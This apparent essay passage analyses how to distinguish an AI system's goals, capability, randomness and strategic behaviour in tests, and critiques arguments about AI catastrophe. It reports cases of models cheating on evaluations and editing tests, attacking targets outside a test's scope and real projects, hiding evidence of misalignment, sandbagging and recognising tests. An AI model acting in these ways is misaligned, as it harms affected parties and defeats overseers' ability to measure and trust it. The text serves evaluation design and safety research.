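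The study doesn't settle the argument about reasoning length, because it used short questions and little or no reasoning. It also measures contradiction rather than error, so a model that gave the same bad advice about drink-driving 20 times would get a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.8 was both the judge and one of the models tested, which is a reason for some caution. However, a much smaller judge model agreed with it on whether a set of answers contained more than one position for 92% of the sets.

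### Different causes with the same score

Hägele and colleagues ask whether AI systems fail by pursuing wrong goals or by being a mess, and they treat bias as the sign of wrong goals. But bias has other causes. RobertM points out that in the artificial task, the small models missed the bottom of the bowl because they were too weak to follow the optimiser's path, not because they were pursuing a different target. Their bias shrank with size because they became more able, which is little evidence of how a capable system's goals would change. A co-author replied that a lack of ability can itself cause a propensity. That is correct, but it means that the measure doesn't identify the cause.

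Widely scattered errors are stronger evidence against a stable wrong goal than consistent errors are for one. A competent agent with such a goal should usually fail in the same way each time, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin to the end of the level, so the goal would poorly explain errors that vary widely between runs. There are exceptions. If an agent acted on its wrong goal in only one run out of a hundred, its error-incoherence on that question would be near 1, by the formula above. An agent that hid its goal whenever it noticed a test would also be an exception, because it would make no errors on the test to split into bias and variance. The paper classes a deceptive agent as a clear case of bias, since it consistently brings about an outcome nobody wanted, but the bias shows up only in situations where the agent acts on its goal.

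Hägele and colleagues themselves point out a further limit, which concerns faulty rewards. They divide bias into two parts:

Bias = Bias from missing the training objective + Bias from a faulty training objective

Hägele and colleagues expect the first part and the variance to shrink towards zero as systems become more capable, because training reduces both. Training doesn't reduce the second part. If a coding agent learns a trick that fools its automatic check, better training will make it use the trick more reliably, and an evaluator who scored the agent with the same check would record no error. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks had no serious faults of this kind, so their results don't show how large the second part would be elsewhere.

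Variance can also have more than one cause. An agent that randomizes its actions to avoid being predicted will look erratic to anyone who marks one action as correct. The rock-paper-scissors program that randomizes to win and the toy that merely throws at random both have an error-incoherence of 0.5, whichever throw the marker counts as correct.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the shopping assistant scores 1 for recommending the cheaper kettle, which is the right choice, and 0 for recommending the more expensive one.

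| Why the assistant recommends what it does | Recommends the right kettle | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It mistakes price for quality | 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| It serves the shop's profit | 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The two names are nearly tied when it draws a token | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| It mixes so that suppliers can't predict it | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

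Thirty runs of the same question would easily distinguish the first two assistants from the last two, but even three thousand would not distinguish the first from the second, or the third from the fourth.

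## How can the four kinds be told apart in tests?

To tell apart explanations that predict the same rate, a tester has to change something that would affect the rate under one explanation but not another, then see whether the rate changes.

### The agent that edits the test

In this invented example, a coding agent receives a program with a bug and an automated test that fails because of it. The agent is supposed to fix the bug, but it could also make the test pass by editing the test. The agent's owner doesn't know whether the agent can fix a bug this difficult, or whether its goal is working software or only passing tests. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent edits the test under each hypothesis.

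| | Wants working software | Wants only passing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Able to fix the bug | 2% | 30% |
| Unable to fix the bug | 30% | 90% |

An agent whose goal is working software might still edit the test if several fixes have failed and it concludes that the test is wrong.

If the owner thinks the four hypotheses are equally likely, her forecast is their average, 38%, and the total variance for one run is 0.38 × 0.62 = 0.2356. By the law of total variance, 0.1324 of this is within the hypotheses and 0.1032 is between them. The variance between hypotheses can be split further because they differ in both goal and capability. The average rate is 16% for agents that want working software and 60% for agents that want only passing tests. The goal's contribution is the square of half that gap, 0.22² = 0.0484. Capability contributes the same amount because the table is symmetrical. The remaining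 0.0064 is an interaction, because being unable to fix the bug raises the rate by 28 percentage points for agents that want working software and by 60 for agents that want only passing tests.

| Source of variance | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.1324 | 56.2% |
| Goal | 0.0484 | 20.5% |
| Capability | 0.0484 | 20.5% |
| Interaction | 0.0064 | 2.7% |

Suppose the owner runs the agent 1,000 times on this bug and it edits the test in 300 of them. That rules out the rates of 2% and 90%. But a well-meaning agent that can't fix the bug and a skilled agent that wants only to pass the tests are equally likely to produce this result. The two explanations started out equally likely, and they remain so even after a million runs.

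The owner can tell the two agents apart by using an easier bug. If both agents can fix it, the one whose goal is working software will edit the test in 2% of runs and the other in 30%. The chance of at least two edits in ten runs is then 1.6% for the first agent and 85% for the second, so ten runs on the easier bug distinguish them better than a million on the harder one. The owner needs to make sure the bug is easy enough. She could check this by locking the test file and seeing whether the agent fixes the bug when it has no other way to pass.

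### When cheating counts as success

METR (2026) ran into a similar problem in a real test in June 2026, when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which Sol cheated.

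| How cheating runs count | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

A hypothetical long task shows why the gap is so wide. In ten runs, a model succeeds twice without cheating, fails three times without cheating and cheats five times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the tester discards the cheating runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The tester wants to know how often the model would have succeeded if it couldn't cheat, and for these ten runs the answer could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. Discarding the cheating runs assumes that the model would have done as well in them as in the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. In METR's case,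 discarding them also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, which makes the highest figure hard to believe. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, while 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6. METR also thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats, so the estimates could change even if the model didn't.

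The best solution is to close the loopholes, run the tasks again, and report attempts at cheating as a separate result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published such attempts for its cybersecurity tests, in which all five models tried to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to the news site The Decoder. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* finds no clear trend with capability and attributes the differences largely to how developers trained the models.

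A set-up error made one of AISI's tests impossible to solve, and the model taking it cheated so persistently that it tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. This resembles the bottom row of the coding example, where being unable to do the task makes cheating more likely, although one case isn't enough to tell by how much. Asking the models for an explanation didn't help much. They described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't discuss it.

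### One attack rate, several causes

AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release and found that, without being asked, it attacked simulated targets outside the scope of a security test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of its runs. Sol did so in only 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to block this behaviour.

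It is tempting to conclude that Astra is more than four times as inclined to break the rules as Sol. But a model completes an attack only if it both tries and succeeds:

P(completes) = P(tries) × P(succeeds | tries)

As an invented example, suppose two models each attempt an attack in 30% of runs, and one succeeds in 97% of its attempts while the other succeeds in 21%. They would complete attacks in about 29% and 6% of runs, almost exactly the rates AISI found, even though they were equally inclined to attack.

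There is separate evidence that the two models differ greatly in ability. In December 2026, AISI published results from tests in which it told models to break into a harder simulated network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that reached the end and Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several caveats, including that nobody was defending the network and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. These caveats matter more for predicting attacks on real companies than for comparing the models.

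The evidence about inclination is mixed. Astra received fewer serious flags than Sol in a simulation of internal tasks, and OpenAI found it significantly less likely to take unauthorised or destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings. These are the developer's own tests, and they cover ordinary work rather than hacking, so a model could easily behave better than its predecessor in them and still behave worse in a security exercise.

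Some of Astra's attacks may also have come from misunderstanding what it was allowed to do. It often asked for permission first, which the other two models never did, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on outside targets, so unclear instructions can't be the whole explanation.

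Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap. If each model had 48 runs, an invented number that fits both percentages, there would be 14 attacks for Astra and 3 for Sol. The 95% confidence intervals would be about 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol, with no overlap.

Counting attempts as well as completed attacks would only partly separate inclination from ability, because a model may not try something it expects to fail at. A tester could therefore also make the attack easy enough for every model to complete, as the owner of the coding agent chose an easier bug.

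### Replaying one decision

In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests. AISI had been comparing seven models on two simulated networks, with 122 runs in total, or fewer than nine on average for each pairing of model and network. That is too few to estimate precisely how often any one model would attack a real project.

Investigators can collect more data by replaying a decision, which means repeatedly restarting the model from a fixed point in the record of the original run and letting it continue. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one such point, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Every replay begins with the same history, so different histories can't explain the gap.

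The 83% figure applies only to runs that reach that point. If, hypothetically, one run in 50 did, attacks by this route would occur in fewer than 2% of all runs. The other models also had to continue a record that Mythos 5 had produced, and they might never have reached that position themselves.

An innocent explanation was that Mythos 5 mistook the target for part of the simulation. Anthropic disclosed four other incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access when it was in fact connected. To test this explanation, AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of its work so far, edited to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The model also agreed that going ahead would be harmful and then attacked anyway.

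The model also wrongly argued that real targets were simulated, but never that simulated targets were real. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model favours conclusions that let it carry on with its task. That is plausible, but a model trained on many simulations might also assume that everything is a simulation, even when told otherwise. To check, a tester could show the same evidence to a copy of the model that has no task to finish. If that copy concludes that the target is real, a general habit of disbelief is a poor explanation.

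### Does the model know it is in a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured it in 12 models, using records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations or tasks. They asked each model several questions about whether a record came from a test, and scored the record by the share of answers that pointed to a test. The models' AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen piece of real use, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Among each company's models, the newest did best.

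In the first systematic measurement, Needham and colleagues (2025) found values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents' tasks. The two studies used different records and questions, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen because they worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another. They also found that all the models tended to judge conversations written by Claude models as more real than others, so the choice of real conversations could change which model scored highest.

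Li and colleagues measured whether models notice a test, not whether noticing it changes their behaviour. They cite evidence on what models say during tests. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs designed to detect scheming, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned it in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. The best evidence that recognition affects behaviour comes from experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals associated with recognition and the models' safety-related behaviour changed.

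An invented example shows how far this can distort a test. Suppose the coding agent edits tests in 1% of runs when it believes it is being tested and in 20% otherwise. It recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 20% of real tasks for tests, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.8. Then

rate in tests = 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8%

rate in real use = 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 20% = 16.2%

The agent misbehaves more than three times as often in real use as in the test. A test can also overstate misbehaviour, because a model that recognises a simulation may think its actions can't hurt anyone. AISI names this kind of awareness as the main limitation of its Astra results, so 29.2% could be too high or too low as a forecast for real use.

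One response is to make tests more realistic. AISI has built a tool that imitates the settings in which companies use models. This is hard to do well. AISI reports that an agent in one of its sandboxes (sealed-off computer environments) identified the institute by name and worked out who one of the human operators was, despite measures meant to prevent this.

Evaluation awareness also makes good results harder to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol cheated so openly, because a developer that catches this would probably catch worse things too. A later model that shows far less misbehaviour may have better goals or may have become better at avoiding detection. METR takes the second possibility seriously because OpenAI told it of incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

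### Doing badly on purpose

A model can also hide a capability by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. A low score caused by the model's goal then looks like a lack of capability.

Careless sandbagging is sometimes easy to detect. On a test of 100 questions with four options each, a model that knows nothing and guesses will get about 25 right, and its chance of getting 10 or fewer is below 1 in 1,000. A score of 10 therefore suggests that the model has some idea of the right answers and is avoiding them, although a faulty answer key or a systematic misunderstanding could have the same effect. But a model that deliberately scored 25 would look just like one that was guessing.

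A more general method is to change the apparent consequences of the score. Suppose a tester gives a model the same 100 questions in two separate conversations. In the first, she says that models with high scores will be deployed. In the second, she says that they will have the tested skill removed. If the model gets 80 right in the first and 50 in the second, the difference is too large to be chance, and a lack of skill can't explain it. Equal scores would be much less informative, because the model might not believe her or might underperform both times.

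The tester can also train the model on good worked answers, as in the experiments with password-locked models. Reading the model's written reasoning is less dependable, as OpenAI found with Astra.

### A test plan

A plan with four changes can combine these methods. Each change targets one kind of unpredictability and can fail in its own way.

| What the tester changes | What the change isolates | What can defeat it |
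|---|---|---|
| The seed, with the model, prompt and tools fixed | Sampling randomness, and how often the behaviour occurs in this situation | Websites or hosted software that change between runs; behaviour too rare for the number of runs |
| The elicitation: better tools, more computing time, training on worked answers | Capability, if the model starts succeeding or stops needing to cheat | Cheating that counts as success; sandbagging; training that changes the goal as well as the skill |
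| The situation, so that the candidate goals call for different actions | The goal, among those the tester has listed | A goal missing from the list; mistaken beliefs about the task; a model that recognises the test |
| The stakes, or who seems to be watching | Strategic behaviour, including good behaviour put on for testers | Stakes or observers that the model doesn't believe in; new wording that also changes what the model thinks is allowed |

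Testers should vary the seed first, because this shows how much the results vary when nothing else changes. If they can't set the seed, they can repeat the run. One easy way to change the elicitation is to allow more computing time, and AISI found that raising the usual limits on it changed measured capability.

Strategic unpredictability needs the most care. Suppose a coding agent edits tests in 30% of runs, but in only 10% when the prompt mentions that a colleague will review its work. The agent may be avoiding detection, or the mention of a review may have reminded it that editing tests is against the rules. To separate these explanations, the tester should state the rule equally clearly in both prompts and vary only whether the prompt mentions the review.

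Changing the stakes can also show whether the agent is randomising to make its edits harder to catch. Suppose that checking a submission takes the reviewer 15 minutes and always reveals an edit, while she loses 50 minutes if she misses one. An agent using the equilibrium mix would edit the test in 15/50 = 30% of runs, because the reviewer then loses 15 minutes on average whether or not she checks. If a missed edit loses her 100 minutes, the rate should fall to 15%. If the agent's reward for passing rises instead, its rate should stay the same, whereas an agent that just wants passing tests will probably edit more. The tester would need about 118 runs at each level of stakes for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 15%.

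Testers can learn more by combining the changes. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, varied 12 features of the situation to see which ones led models to act without authorisation. Six were strategic and six were not. They estimated the size of each effect with generalised linear models. For behaviour that either happens or doesn't, the usual model of this type is

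log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where p is the probability of the behaviour, each x is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it isn't, and each b is the size of that feature's effect.

In the coding example, let one x stand for being unable to fix the bug and the other for wanting only passing tests. The odds of an edit are 1 to 49 if neither is true, 3 to 7 if only one is, and 9 to 1 if both are. Each feature multiplies the odds by 21, whether or not the other is present, so the interaction that made up 2.7% of the variance disappears on this scale. A tester who finds an interaction in percentage points should therefore check the odds before concluding that inability strengthens the effect of a bad goal.

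The choice of situations also affects the results. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* acknowledges the criticism that researchers find worrying behaviour by searching for it. If a tester picks a situation because the model misbehaved there, the rate of misbehaviour she measures will usually be higher than the rate in ordinary use. Part of that rate may also be luck if she picked the worst of many situations after only a few runs in each. She can correct for the luck by running the chosen situation again and counting only the new runs.

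## Which arguments about AI risk confuse the kinds?

Many arguments about AI risk use evidence of one kind of unpredictability to draw a conclusion about another. Optimists and pessimists both make this mistake, though most of their arguments still contain a useful point.

Two works from 2025 represent the opposing positions. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that building a superintelligence with methods like today's would kill everyone on Earth. MIRI's research leaders put the probability of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to stay in control of AI, as they have of earlier technologies. They call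 catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. In catastrophic misalignment, an AI system does enormous harm by acting against the intentions of its developer or user.

### Random words and random errors

Some people argue that a language model can't have aims because it only draws likely next words. This argument has some merit, since nothing in the procedure for drawing a token refers to an outcome, and people often talk carelessly about what machines want. Even Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity?*, which uses the language of aims, concedes that such language can sound overly anthropomorphic.

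Sampling randomness can't settle questions about a system's goals. The poker program Pluribus draws its moves at random, and it still beat professionals. Suppose a driver is ten junctions from the airport. At each junction, he has a 70% chance of taking a road that brings him one junction closer and a 30% chance of taking one that brings him one junction further away. He gains 0.4 of a junction each time on average, so he needs about 10/0.4 = 25 junctions instead of ten, but he will get there eventually. We can infer his aim from which road gets the 70%, because that would change if the airport were somewhere else.

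Random sampling is not evidence that a model has a goal, and today's models may not have a stable one. MIRI expects superintelligent systems to be different because it regards solving long problems as essentially the same as goal-oriented behaviour. In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen gives a similar reason for retracting an earlier inference from how language models seem to behave. He now thinks that useful superhuman capability requires a system to choose actions based on the outcomes it expects, since it couldn't otherwise get past new obstacles.

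That is plausible for a single task, but it doesn't show that the system has lasting goals. A coding agent that works around ten obstacles to fix a bug must in some sense be aiming to fix it. It doesn't follow that the agent wants anything once the bug is fixed, or that it would want the same thing in its next task. High capability is good evidence that a system can pursue outcomes, but much weaker evidence about which outcomes it will pursue.

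A related mistake is to infer that capable systems won't pursue a wrong goal because their errors look random. The blog post that accompanied *The Hot Mess of AI* comes close to this when it suggests that future failures may resemble industrial accidents. A system's steps can vary randomly while its goal stays fixed, just as twenty drivers like the one above could take different routes to the same wrong airport.

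Random errors protect against harm when an agent can't recover from them. If a single wrong turn ended the journey, a driver with a 70% chance of getting each of ten turns right would reach the airport only 2.8% of the time (0.7¹⁰). An equally error-prone agent that needs ten correct steps in a row to do serious damage will therefore usually fail. The protection weakens as systems get better at noticing and correcting their mistakes.

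### A thousand copies

Another argument mistakenly treats a system as safe if it always gives the same output for the same input. Fixed outputs can add safety in ordinary engineering. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend fail-safes, which make a malfunctioning system fall back on a predefined rule or a hard-coded action. These add safety because somebody chose the action and checked it. Greedy decoding also fixes a language model's output, but nobody chose that output. It removes sampling randomness, which makes failures easier to reproduce and diagnose, but leaves people just as uncertain about the system's goal and capability.

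Repeatable output can even make rare failures worse for a company that runs many copies of one system, because copies that receive the same input will fail together. In a hypothetical example, a company runs 1,000 copies of a purchasing agent, each with a 1% chance of paying a fraudulent supplier on any given day. If the copies fail independently, each mistake comes from a separate random draw. If one shared fault causes the mistakes, all 1,000 copies pay the supplier on 1% of days and none do on the others.

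With n copies and a probability p for each, both fleets average np = 10 bad payments a day. The variances are very different:

Independent fleet: np(1 − p) = 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 9.9

Linked fleet: n²p(1 − p) = 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 9,900

The table also includes a mixed fleet, in which a shared fault makes every copy err on 0.5% of days. On other days, each copy errs independently with a probability of just over 0.5%, so each copy's overall error rate is still 1%.

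| | Independent fleet | Mixed fleet | Linked fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of copies that misbehave | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Variance | 9.9 | about 4,930 | 9,900 |
| Chance that none misbehaves | 0.004% | 0.6% | 99% |
| Chance that all 1,000 misbehave | practically zero | 0.5% | 1% |
| Chance that at least two of three chosen copies misbehave | 0.03% | 0.51% | 1% |

If the company's staff can reverse up to 50 bad payments a day, they can manage the independent fleet, which will almost never make more than that. The linked fleet will exceed that limit three or four times a year. Anyone who hears that an agent has a 1% error rate and plans for about ten errors a day is assuming, perhaps without realising it, that the errors are independent.

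The last row shows what happens if the company lets three copies vote on each payment. In the independent fleet, the majority is wrong only if at least two copies err, and the probability of that is 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.0298%. In the linked fleet, all three copies choose the same wrong supplier when they err, so voting prevents no errors. In the mixed fleet, voting removes nearly all of the independent errors but none of the shared ones.

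Real fleets lie somewhere in between. Copies of one model have the same weights, so a gap in the model's knowledge or a badly learned goal is common to all of them. Usually they also have similar instructions. But they serve different customers, read different web pages and draw different tokens, so a shared fault may come out in some copies and not in others. If ρ is the correlation between any two copies, the variance is

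np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With 1,000 copies, even a correlation of 0.01 raises the variance from 9.9 to about 109.

Communication can also make copies' behavior correlated, as the agents' message board apparently did in the Hugging Face attack. Buying models from several companies should lower the correlation, but it may not fall to zero because those models are trained on much of the same text.

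Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about policy. If many products rely on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they extend this point and argue that keeping powerful AI in few hands is a brittle defence because it relies on a single chokepoint. They would rather spread defences across society. This argument is strong as long as those defences fail independently. If every hospital and power company protected itself with the same AI model, one flaw could defeat all their defences at once.

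### Unpredictable, so probably catastrophic

MIRI's introduction to AI risk, *The problem* (2025), accepts that nobody can predict exactly what a superintelligence would do. It also warns against concluding from this that good and bad outcomes are equally likely, which would be like giving a lottery ticket a 50% chance of winning because it will either win or lose.

The warning is correct, but ignorance is no better a reason to expect the worst. We know that a lottery ticket will probably lose because we know how the lottery works, not because the draw is unpredictable. Some people conclude that a superintelligence would bring about a terrible result because its moves would be unpredictable, which confuses Vingean uncertainty with knowledge of a bad goal. A weak chess player can't predict a champion's moves either, but he expects nothing worse than losing the game.

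Unpredictable moves do make a bad goal more dangerous, because defenders don't know what to guard against. Let b be the probability that a system has a catastrophic goal and the power to act on it, and s the probability that people would stop it in time. The probability of catastrophe by this route is

b × (1 − s).

Unpredictability lowers s, but if b is 1%, the result can't exceed 1% even when s is zero. Only evidence about goals and capabilities could justify a figure like MIRI's.

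### Counting possible goals

*The problem* supplies such a premise by claiming that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for us. *Instrumental Convergence?* sets out a well-known version of this argument, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in 2014. It combines instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If so, a superintelligence is unlikely to want what we want. Even one that only wanted to calculate the digits of π would often have reason to take resources and remove threats, and people could be both a resource and a threat to it.

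This is a counting argument, because it moves from the share of possible goals that are bad to the probability that the actual goal is bad. The step is valid only if every goal is equally likely, but training favors some goals over others. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares it with the creationist argument that a working protein could never arise because so few arrangements of amino acids work. That calculation ignores natural selection, which builds new proteins by modifying old ones. An AI system picked at random would be an untrained network, which produces noise. Real systems learn from human text, and developers build them by modifying earlier systems they have already studied.

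It isn't even clear what treating all goals equally would mean, because "a random goal" has no definite meaning until someone says how to choose it. Bertrand's paradox, a 19th-century puzzle, shows the same problem with random chords, which are straight lines joining two points on a circle. A chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle if its midpoint lies less than half a radius from the centre. If we choose the midpoint at random along a radius, the probability of such a chord is 1/2. If we choose it at random from the whole area of the circle, the probability is 1/4, because a circle with half the radius has a quarter of the area.

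In the CoinRun experiment, for example, moving the coin in a few training levels left the list of possible goals unchanged but made the agent much more likely to pursue the coin.

Bayes' rule shows what a count does contribute:

odds of a good goal = (good goals / bad goals) × (average weight of a good goal / average weight of a bad one)

A goal's weight here is the probability that training produces it. Suppose one possible goal in a million is good. If training makes the average good goal a million times as likely as the average bad one, it is about equally likely to produce a good goal or a bad one. We can use the count to work out how strongly training must favor good goals, but not to find out whether it does.

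*Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* tries to close this gap by arguing that any sufficiently capable system will earn as much reward as it can during training, whatever its goal, because otherwise training would change that goal and leave it unfulfilled. It concludes that training can't favour one goal over another. This may be right about a system that already has a long-term goal and understands that it is in training. But if training stops affecting the goal at that point, the system should keep roughly the goal that earlier training shaped, which might be bad but wouldn't be random.

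### The better argument for a wrong goal

Gyges believes that the counting argument is, and always has been, the core of MIRI's position. Some of the quotations he collects support this, including the claim that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours however anyone trains it. But Yudkowsky and Soares also have an argument about how training works that doesn't depend on counting.

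They set it out in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their book. Squirrels hide nuts by instinct, probably without understanding that they will need food in winter. Planning for winter would require a much more sophisticated brain, and the instinct evolved first. Similarly, a taste for sugar could evolve in humans more easily than a concept of nutrition, and it worked well as a substitute until people could manufacture sweets.

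Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent, the step-by-step method that adjusts a model's weights, tends to find whatever mechanism most easily produces the rewarded behaviour. Their example from current AI is flattery. Training often rewarded it, and in their account the models ended up with something like an urge to flatter, which can be dangerous to users at risk of psychosis.

This is a good argument that a trained system may end up with a goal its developers did not intend, and the CoinRun agent is a small example. The argument is about goal uncertainty and does not rely on random sampling or unpredictable moves.

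Critics of this argument mostly attack its comparison with evolution. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* proposes that training a model for a task is more like breeding animals than like natural selection. That seems a better analogy, since developers can choose what to reward and change it when they dislike the result. However, breeders, like developers, select on what they can see, so they could miss a trait that only appears in new surroundings.

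The harder step is from an unintended goal to extinction. *But why would the AI kill us?* gives two conditions for it: the AI's goals have nothing to do with ours, and more resources would help it achieve them. Soares says much the same on the podcast Clearer Thinking, describing systems that don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, killing people as a side effect.

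"At all" is a strong condition. A taste for sugar is a poor stand-in for nutrition, but people who have it still eat, and most also care somewhat about their health. A system that learned an imperfect version of concern for people might still care about them somewhat. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a stand-in drifts further from its original purpose as new options appear, just as the tastiest food is now bad for us. This could well happen, but how far it goes depends on the system and its training, which can't be determined by counting possible goals or telling a story about squirrels. Kraus (2025) reaches a verdict on their book consistent with this uncertainty in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. The argument shows that a dangerous goal is a serious possibility, but not that it is nearly certain.

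### Unpredictable, so nothing can be said

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from uncertainty and refuse to discuss the probability of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor give the best reasons for distrusting estimates of it. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from a precise model of the game. AI catastrophe has neither a useful set of past cases nor a precise model. The estimates are therefore personal judgements, and they often differ by orders of magnitude.

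They still want policies that would help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI turns out to be right. It is a mistake to treat the lack of a numerical estimate as a reason to do nothing. Future of Life Institute's *Predicting the Future of Life* (2016) criticizes an imaginary "Unconcerned Expert" for this, whose answer gives no guidance on how much to spend on reducing a risk.

Some forecasts are also possible when the details are unpredictable. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) notes that nobody can predict the weather more than about ten days ahead, because tiny measurement errors grow so fast. A farmer can still use historical averages to predict that July will be warmer than January. This helps less with AI catastrophe, which has no historical average, but a forecaster should still ask which quantities remain predictable before giving up.

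A decision may also not require a precise probability. A precaution that costs c and guards against a loss of L is worth taking if it lowers the probability of the loss by more than c/L. Suppose a precaution costs £1 million and guards against a loss of £10 billion. It is worth taking if it lowers the probability of that loss by more than 1 in 10,000, so two people who put the risk at 1% and 50% could both agree to it. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a policy can have unknown effects of its own, and that restricting access to AI might even increase the risk. This is a strong objection to sweeping restrictions, but a weaker one to cheap measures whose side effects people understand.

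Their argument is weaker when they use the two types of uncertainty to separate speculative risks from others. They call a risk speculative if research could show whether its true value is zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and further measurements resolved the question. They put catastrophic misalignment in the same group as the asteroid, but argue that the risk of nuclear war mostly reflects how events will unfold, so more observation won't resolve it.

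This is a reasonable classification of goal uncertainty, but the word "speculative" makes a risk sound small, and the definition doesn't imply that. Before the new measurements, 2% was the right figure for the asteroid, and the measurements could have raised it to 100%. Epistemic uncertainty is a reason to investigate before deciding, provided that the evidence will arrive in time. Astronomers had about seven years, and observing an asteroid doesn't change its course. Researchers who study an AI system's goals may have less time, and the system may behave differently when it recognises a test.

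The same point counts against MIRI's probability of above 90%, which implies that the open questions about goals are nearly settled. The argument about proxies doesn't settle them.

### A clean record in testing

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt catastrophic misalignment mainly because organisations adopt technology in stages. A system has to do well in less important decisions before anyone lets it make important ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order too literally, it might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run a factory.

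Staged testing should catch that robot because it lacks a capability, common sense, and doesn't try to hide this. A robot that understood what its owners wanted but had a different goal could still fetch the paperclips as they wanted every time. Anyone who concludes from a clean record that a system has no inclination to misbehave is assuming that its propensity in tests reveals its goal.

In the following invented example, a tester considers three hypotheses about an agent and then sees 300 runs without any misbehaviour.

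| Hypothesis | Before testing | After 300 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| It has no harmful goal | 80% | 88.9% |
| It has a harmful goal and acts on it in 5% of test runs | 10% | practically zero |
| It has a harmful goal and hides it in every test | 10% | 11.1% |

The tests are worth running because they lower the total probability of a harmful goal from 20% to 11.1%. But they also slightly raise the probability of a hidden goal, and another million clean runs of the same sort wouldn't lower the total further.

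Training can make this worse if developers punish the misbehaviour they catch and carry on. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* describes a hypothetical AI called Alex. Each round of punishment makes Alex more patient or harder to detect, without improving its aims, until the developers see no misbehaviour. Punishment could also improve a real system's aims, and a clean record alone wouldn't show which had happened.

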